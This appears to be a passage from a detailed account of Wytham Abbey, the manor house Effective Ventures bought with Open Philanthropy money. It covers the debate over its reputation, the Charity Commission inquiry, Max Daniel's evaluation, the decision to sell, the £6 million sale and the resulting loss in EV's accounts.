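Other critics rejected the idea that this was a problem of image. They said the public was responding sensibly to what it could see. Suppose an outsider thinks that one charity in ten is badly run, and that a badly run charity is three times as likely as a well-run one to buy a manor house without publishing its reasons. After hearing of such a purchase, the outsider should raise the probability that the charity is badly run from 10% to 25%. The missing figures mattered so much because evidence about the decision could lower that estimate,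 while better publicity could not.

Kulveit called the whole debate bikeshedding, which means arguing at length about small matters because everyone can understand them. For example, a committee may approve a nuclear reactor in minutes and then spend an hour on the bicycle shed. He thought the movement had far larger decisions to discuss, such as which AI research to support. According to nikos, people cared how EV had handled a small decision because they could learn from it how EV might handle a large one. Kulveit accepted the principle but thought this case revealed little, and that what it did reveal was mildly reassuring.

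Another defender predicted that everyone would remember FTX but nobody would remember the house. Zabel wrote in December 2022 that Open Philanthropy, as a funder, had discussed how the purchase would reflect on it, including with its communications team, but had paid too little attention to the effect on the wider movement. She called this her mistake and regretted it, but still thought that a funder should rarely reject a good grant because of how it looks.

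Berger expressed a more specific regret in 2024. He had not thought it his place to stop the grant because he judged that it posed no major risk to Open Philanthropy as an institution. He had failed to foresee that people would parody the house as an "effective altruist castle" and treat it as a symbol of hypocrisy, which harmed many people who had nothing to do with it. He now wanted a stricter standard for spending that could look extravagant and harm a wider community, though he also worried about organisations becoming too afraid for their reputations to act.

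Cotton-Barratt also partly changed his view. In 2024 he said he had meant that reputation should not drive decisions, not that it should have no influence. He said he had sometimes found it distasteful even to work out what other people might think of him or his organisations, and that he now considered this a mistake.

### The Charity Commission inquiry

The collapse of FTX led the Charity Commission to open a statutory inquiry into EV on 19 December 2022, about two weeks after Torres's tweet. EV had reported the exchange's bankruptcy to the regulator on 19 November, before the row about the house began. When the inquiry became public, Civil Society's *Commission probes charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2023) reported that the regulator had seen no indication of wrongdoing by the trustees.

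The Charity Commission's inquiry examined the risk to EV's assets and whether the trustees were meeting their legal duty to protect them. It also looked at EV's governance, including the trustees' relationships with funders and how EV handled conflicts of interest. The Commission reported on 22 May 2024 that the trustees had acted quickly and diligently after FTX failed. They had set the FTX money aside, and EV later returned about $4.2 million under a settlement.

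The Commission was more critical of EV's governance. One trustee had been chief executive of the FTX Foundation and another an unpaid adviser to its Future Fund, and it was not always clear whether they were acting for EV or for FTX's charitable arm. EV had no formal process for identifying conflicts of interest and gave trustees no training on them. It did not always follow its financial policies or review them regularly as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. However, the Commission found no evidence that EV had failed to manage any conflict over FTX's money, or that a trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

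In its response, Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed a finding of "no wrongdoing". The regulator, the Charity Commission (2024), was a little more guarded in its press release, saying that it had found no evidence of improper conduct and describing the weaknesses that EV had since corrected.

The inquiry report does not mention Wytham Abbey, Open Philanthropy's grant or Zabel's dual role. The inquiry's remit was wide enough to cover a trustee who worked for a major funder, but its findings on conflicts of interest concern only the two trustees connected with FTX. Some of the weaknesses the report describes do date from when EV took on the project. For example, EV did not require new trustees to disclose potential conflicts of interest until October 2022, six months after it bought the house.

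## The decision to sell, and the sale

By March 2024, Open Philanthropy had reviewed the Abbey and decided to stop funding it. Max Daniel, who led the evaluation, also recommended that EV sell the house. He had been MacAskill's chief of staff and chair of the EA Infrastructure Fund, one of EV's grantmaking funds. After EV announced the sale, he explained his reasoning on the EA Forum in some detail but gave no figures.

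### Daniel's evaluation

Daniel counted three kinds of benefit:

- The house saved money on events that would have happened anyway, because their organisers would otherwise have paid for another venue.
- It made counterfactual events possible, meaning events that would not have taken place without it. Some organisers could not have raised money for a venue in time, or had nobody to find one and arrange the food. Daniel thought that having the house available probably also made people more likely to think of running a retreat at all.
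- It improved some events. The house was secluded, several people told him that its atmosphere suited their events, and the staff had experience of hosting. Elsewhere, some of the events would have been shorter or would not have been residential, leaving less time for conversation.

He then compared the value of these benefits with the cost of running the house, leaving aside the money tied up in the building. On the Abbey's record so far, running it clearly cost more than Open Philanthropy would now pay for the benefits. He wrote that the project would have comfortably passed the funding bar Open Philanthropy used before November 2022.

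The same events could merit funding under Open Philanthropy's 2021 standard but not under its later one. Suppose that a year of workshops at the Abbey did as much good as £1.5 million, an invented figure, spent on the weakest grants Open Philanthropy would accept in 2021. If its weakest acceptable grants later did twice as much good per pound, it should pay at most £750,000 for the same workshops. The Abbey spent about £964,000 in its last year of operation, excluding depreciation. That is less than £1.5 million but more than £750,000. Berger's account suggests that the value of an extra pound had at least doubled.

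*Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) described two reductions in the money available. Open Philanthropy's assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price dropped, and had since recovered about half of that loss. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund mattered more for work on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy had expected the fund to give tens of billions of dollars eventually, and after the collapse it cut its estimate of total donor spending in the field by more than half.

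Where it lacks clear data, Open Philanthropy assumes that the good done by spending grows with the logarithm of total spending, F. An extra pound then does good in proportion to 1/F, so halving F doubles the value of the next pound. The Abbey now had to compete with much better uses of the money. Berger did not think this alone made the original grant a mistake. In his view, a funder whose grants all still looked good after its expected funding halved would have been spending too cautiously before.

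Daniel's comparison with the old bar covers only running costs, so it does not show that buying the house was a good use of money by the standards of 2021. The loss on the building alone was about £180,000 per event, over roughly 50 events.

Daniel next asked whether the Abbey was likely to improve. He saw reasons to expect lower costs and greater benefits, and found this a much closer call, but he was not optimistic enough to recommend more funding. One problem was that the house had 27 bedrooms and 18 bathrooms, which limited the kinds of event it suited. Cotton-Barratt had liked the Abbey partly because its common rooms could hold more than 40 people, but if 40 guests had stayed overnight, some would have had to share bedrooms.

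Reputation mattered in the evaluation because some organisations might not hold events at a house with such bad publicity. Some were more worried about being associated with effective altruism in general, which would have been a problem for any venue the movement owned. Daniel ranked reputation among his ten most important considerations but not in the top three. He placed it below the Abbey's track record, the physical limits of the building and his assumptions about the value of different kinds of event.

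This settled whether Open Philanthropy should pay the running costs, but another donor might have paid them, so Daniel separately considered whether EV should keep so much money in a house. He compared the likely returns on property and shares, looked at how prices of similar properties had changed, and allowed for risk and the rent EV was giving up. He also considered whether donors concerned with catastrophic risks together held too little property of this kind. He concluded that keeping the house would cost more than any realistic outside funding or change to the project could make up for.

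At a 4% return, keeping the house would cost £600,000 a year in lost income if it was worth £15 million, but £240,000 if it was worth only £6 million. Daniel did not say what value he used. If it was close to the purchase price, he greatly overestimated how much money a sale would release, which would weaken his argument about lost income. However, a house that had fallen so far in value was still a poor investment.

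### The board's decision

Berger wrote on 27 March 2024 that Open Philanthropy had recently asked EV to sell, as their pre-purchase agreement allowed. EV's trustees decided that month to close the project and put the house on the market. Neither the announcement nor the accounts give the exact day, but people were discussing the announcement online by about 28 March.

The missing date matters because the board was changing. Effective Ventures gave these dates for the trustees who served in March:

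| Trustee | Time on the board |
|---|---|
| Tasha McCauley | until 14 March 2024 |
| J. Winchell | until 20 March 2024 |
| Claire Zabel | until 28 March 2024 |
| L. Quirk | from 23 May 2023 |
| Eli Rose | from 9 February 2024 |
| Patrick Gruban | from 20 March 2024 |

McCauley and Zabel were the only two remaining of the six trustees who had been on the board when it took on the project. Zabel and Rose, who were both entitled to vote, worked for Open Philanthropy, the funder that had asked for the sale. By then, EV required trustees to disclose conflicts of interest before each resolution, but it did not publish who voted on the sale. Rob Gledhill had been chief executive since 1 January.

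EV could have refused, but Open Philanthropy provided £14.4 million of EV's £31.7 million income that year. EV also had its own reason to sell, because its trustees had decided in November 2023 to turn all its projects into independent organisations and eventually close the charity. To keep running, the Abbey would have needed a new owner as well as a new funder.

Civil Society's *Crypto-backed charity plans closure and £17m Oxford property sale* quotes a statement by Elizabeth Garrett, the project's managing director, explaining that the project had not met its major funders' standard and that the board had decided to sell. EV said the project's money would run out at the end of April.

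### The dispute over motive

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, thought EV and Open Philanthropy were protecting their reputations, and did not believe that cost-effectiveness had driven the decision. He based this mostly on conversations. People close to the decision had seemed far more interested in publicity than in whether the venue was worth its cost, and Open Philanthropy staff had told him that they now gave reputation much more weight when making grants. He doubted that even a favourable analysis would have prevented the sale.

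Habryka worried about the precedent. He argued that if funders close useful projects because they look bad, people have less reason to concentrate on doing good work. He asked readers to imagine that GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, rejected its most cost-effective charity because the charity's sanitation work was too unpleasant to attract donations. One commenter replied that this would defeat GiveWell's purpose of giving impartial recommendations, but that a venue exists to support other work, so its effect on donors, recruits and morale is part of its usefulness. The commenter also suspected that local organisers who had lost funding resented having to defend the house.

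Daniel directly contradicted Habryka's main claim but gave some support to the suspicion behind it. If the Abbey had looked more cost-effective, he would have spent longer considering how it affected other organisations' reputations. He guessed he would have found this a moderately strong reason against funding it, and he might still have recommended closure. He also expected his superiors, and possibly Moskovitz and Tuna, to examine a favourable recommendation more closely than usual. This probably made him less willing to look for ways to rescue the project, though he said grant investigators rarely spend much time on that.

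Cotton-Barratt, whom Open Philanthropy had consulted briefly, understood that the decision was based on a proper cost-benefit analysis. He thought Berger might have accepted a mildly favourable result as reason enough to keep the project, since most of the damage to reputation had already been done. This did not reassure Habryka, because a project that was still attracting bad publicity might be treated differently.

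EV's accounts make Daniel's explanation credible. The Abbey was hosting far fewer events than planned, at about £48,000 each excluding depreciation, which was reason enough for a funder with a much higher bar to stop paying. Reputation probably had more influence on how hard anyone tried to save the Abbey than on the decision to stop funding it.

Some of the remaining disagreement was about the value of the events. Kulveit guessed that Open Philanthropy had a spreadsheet estimating this value, and that he would disagree with some of its assumptions. Cotton-Barratt's disagreement was more about time. He had guessed that continued funding might look unwise in 2026 but wise by the early 2030s. At the Abbey's last annual rate of spending, seven more years would have cost about £6.7 million, besides the money tied up in the house. Daniel also expected some improvement, but not enough to justify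 waiting.

### Closing before a buyer was found

Habryka also thought that, even if selling was right, EV should have kept holding events until it found a buyer. A house like this could take years to sell, and EV would have to pay for its upkeep in the meantime.

Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* records £338,253 of spending from the Abbey's fund that year, excluding the write-down in the building's value. The house hosted no events during the year. About £150,000 of the spending was depreciation, so keeping the house empty cost roughly £190,000. Running it as a venue would have cost about £775,000 more, or £39,000 per event at 20 events a year.

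That is about a fifth less than the £48,000 per event the Abbey had been spending. Habryka was therefore right if Open Philanthropy valued the events at only slightly less than their full running cost. Daniel's statement that the cost "clearly exceeded" what the funder would pay suggests a wider gap, but this can't be confirmed without his figures.

EV would also have needed someone to pay. In June 2024 its free reserves, the unrestricted money it could readily spend, were £1.3 million in deficit. Another commenter wondered whether bookings made months ahead would put off buyers. Habryka thought they wouldn't, because buyers of such houses often expect to wait six months before taking possession. The sale took 18 months, long enough for about 30 more events at 20 a year.

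### Asking prices and sale

Savills, the estate agent, first offered the house for about what EV had paid. The price fell twice before EV sold it.

| Date | Event | Price |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | EV buys the house | £14,976,340 |
| May 2024 | First asking price | £15 million |
| April 2025 | Reduced asking price | £12 million |
| August 2025 | Final asking price | £5.95 million |
| 11 November 2025 | EV completes the sale | £6 million |

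Zoopla's *27 bed detached house for sale* gave the £12 million price and suggested that the house could remain an events venue or become a family home. The buyer would get the freehold of the house and gardens, but only a lease until 2404 on the parkland and paddocks. Rightmove later marked the house as under offer, and Zoopla listed it as sold subject to contract, with a guide price of £5.95 million.

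Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) also gave the sale price as £5.95 million, citing EV's accounts, but the accounts give £6 million. EV gave the same £6 million figure when it announced completion, and described the price as in line with the final guide price. Civil Society may have used the guide price, or EV may have rounded up. The difference is less than 1%. Neither Civil Society nor EV named the buyer.

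### The loss in the accounts

EV received £8,976,340 less than it had paid, a loss of 60%. The loss was far more than the "low millions" that Open Philanthropy had expected the whole project to cost. It excludes running costs, selling fees and what the money could have earned elsewhere. At 4% a year, £15 million would have earned about £2.3 million between the purchase and the sale.

The accounts show a slightly smaller figure, an impairment of £8,593,798. An impairment is the loss an owner records when an asset is worth less than its value in the books. EV's notes allow the calculation to be reconstructed:

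| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of the house in EV's books | £15,046,455 |
| Depreciation already charged | £452,656 |
| Remaining book value | £14,593,799 |
| Value after the write-down | £6,000,000 |
| Impairment | £8,593,799 |

The last figure differs from EV's by £1 because of rounding. The cost is about £70,000 more than the purchase price, probably because EV included spending on improvements. The impairment is smaller than the loss on the purchase price because EV had already counted £452,656 of the fall in value as depreciation.

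EV's 2024 accounts can make the loss on the Abbey look larger than it was. They list £16,205,328 of fixed assets as held for sale, of which the Abbey accounted for about £14.7 million. The total also included Lakeside, a property in Oxford that EV used for accommodation, which had a book value of about £1.4 million and sold for £1.2 million.

The trustees approved those accounts on 11 March 2025 without writing down the Abbey's value. The house had then been on the market at £15 million for about ten months, and the first price cut came in April 2025. The trustees approved the next year's accounts in January 2026, when they already knew the sale price.

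### Whether to wait

EV said it had lowered the price on the advice of Savills and specialists at Knight Frank, another estate agent, because the market for country houses had weakened. It could have kept the house until prices recovered, but it considered this a form of speculation and preferred to put its money and attention into its charitable work.

One critic replied that EV had sold in a hurry to escape the bad publicity and could have saved a great deal by waiting. He later conceded that the amount EV lost by not waiting was uncertain and might be zero. Another participant pointed out that 18 months was not obviously a quick sale, and that waiting also costs money. A third thought EV had probably overpaid in 2022, in which case a market recovery might not have raised the price to what EV had paid.

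Waiting another year would have cost about £190,000 in upkeep and £240,000 in lost income on £6 million, which together come to about 7% of the sale price. To come out ahead by selling in late 2030, EV would have needed about £8.3 million. The house might sell for that much by then, but EV was planning to close, so waiting would have meant staying open or finding another charity willing to take the house.

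In its statement on the sale, EV endorsed Daniel's view that the team had run the project well and that events beyond anyone's control had put it below the funding bar. FTX's collapse did much to raise that bar, so this view fairly explains why the funding ended, but it does not explain a £9 million loss on a building that EV had chosen and whose price it had accepted.

### The proceeds and EV's closure

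EV first said that the proceeds, after selling costs, would go to high-impact charities. On 3 May 2024 it added that it would spend some of the money on its own general costs, reasoning that it was itself a high-impact charity. When the sale completed, EV repeated that the recipients would include its own operations. The trustees could use the money this way because the house was in a designated fund. EV's free reserves were only £62,563 in June 2025, so the money was useful to it. The accounts for that year end before the sale, so they do not show how EV divided the proceeds.

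By then, most of EV's other projects had left. Longview and BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, became independent in February 2024. Giving What We Can and GovAI followed later that year, and 80,000 Hours left in March 2025. EA Funds was due to merge with CEA on 1 July 2025. EV's average number of employees fell from 109 to 68 in a year.

In its 2024 accounts, EV expected to close in 2025 or later. In January 2026, the trustees changed this to 2026 or later and said they expected the remaining projects to leave within the coming year.
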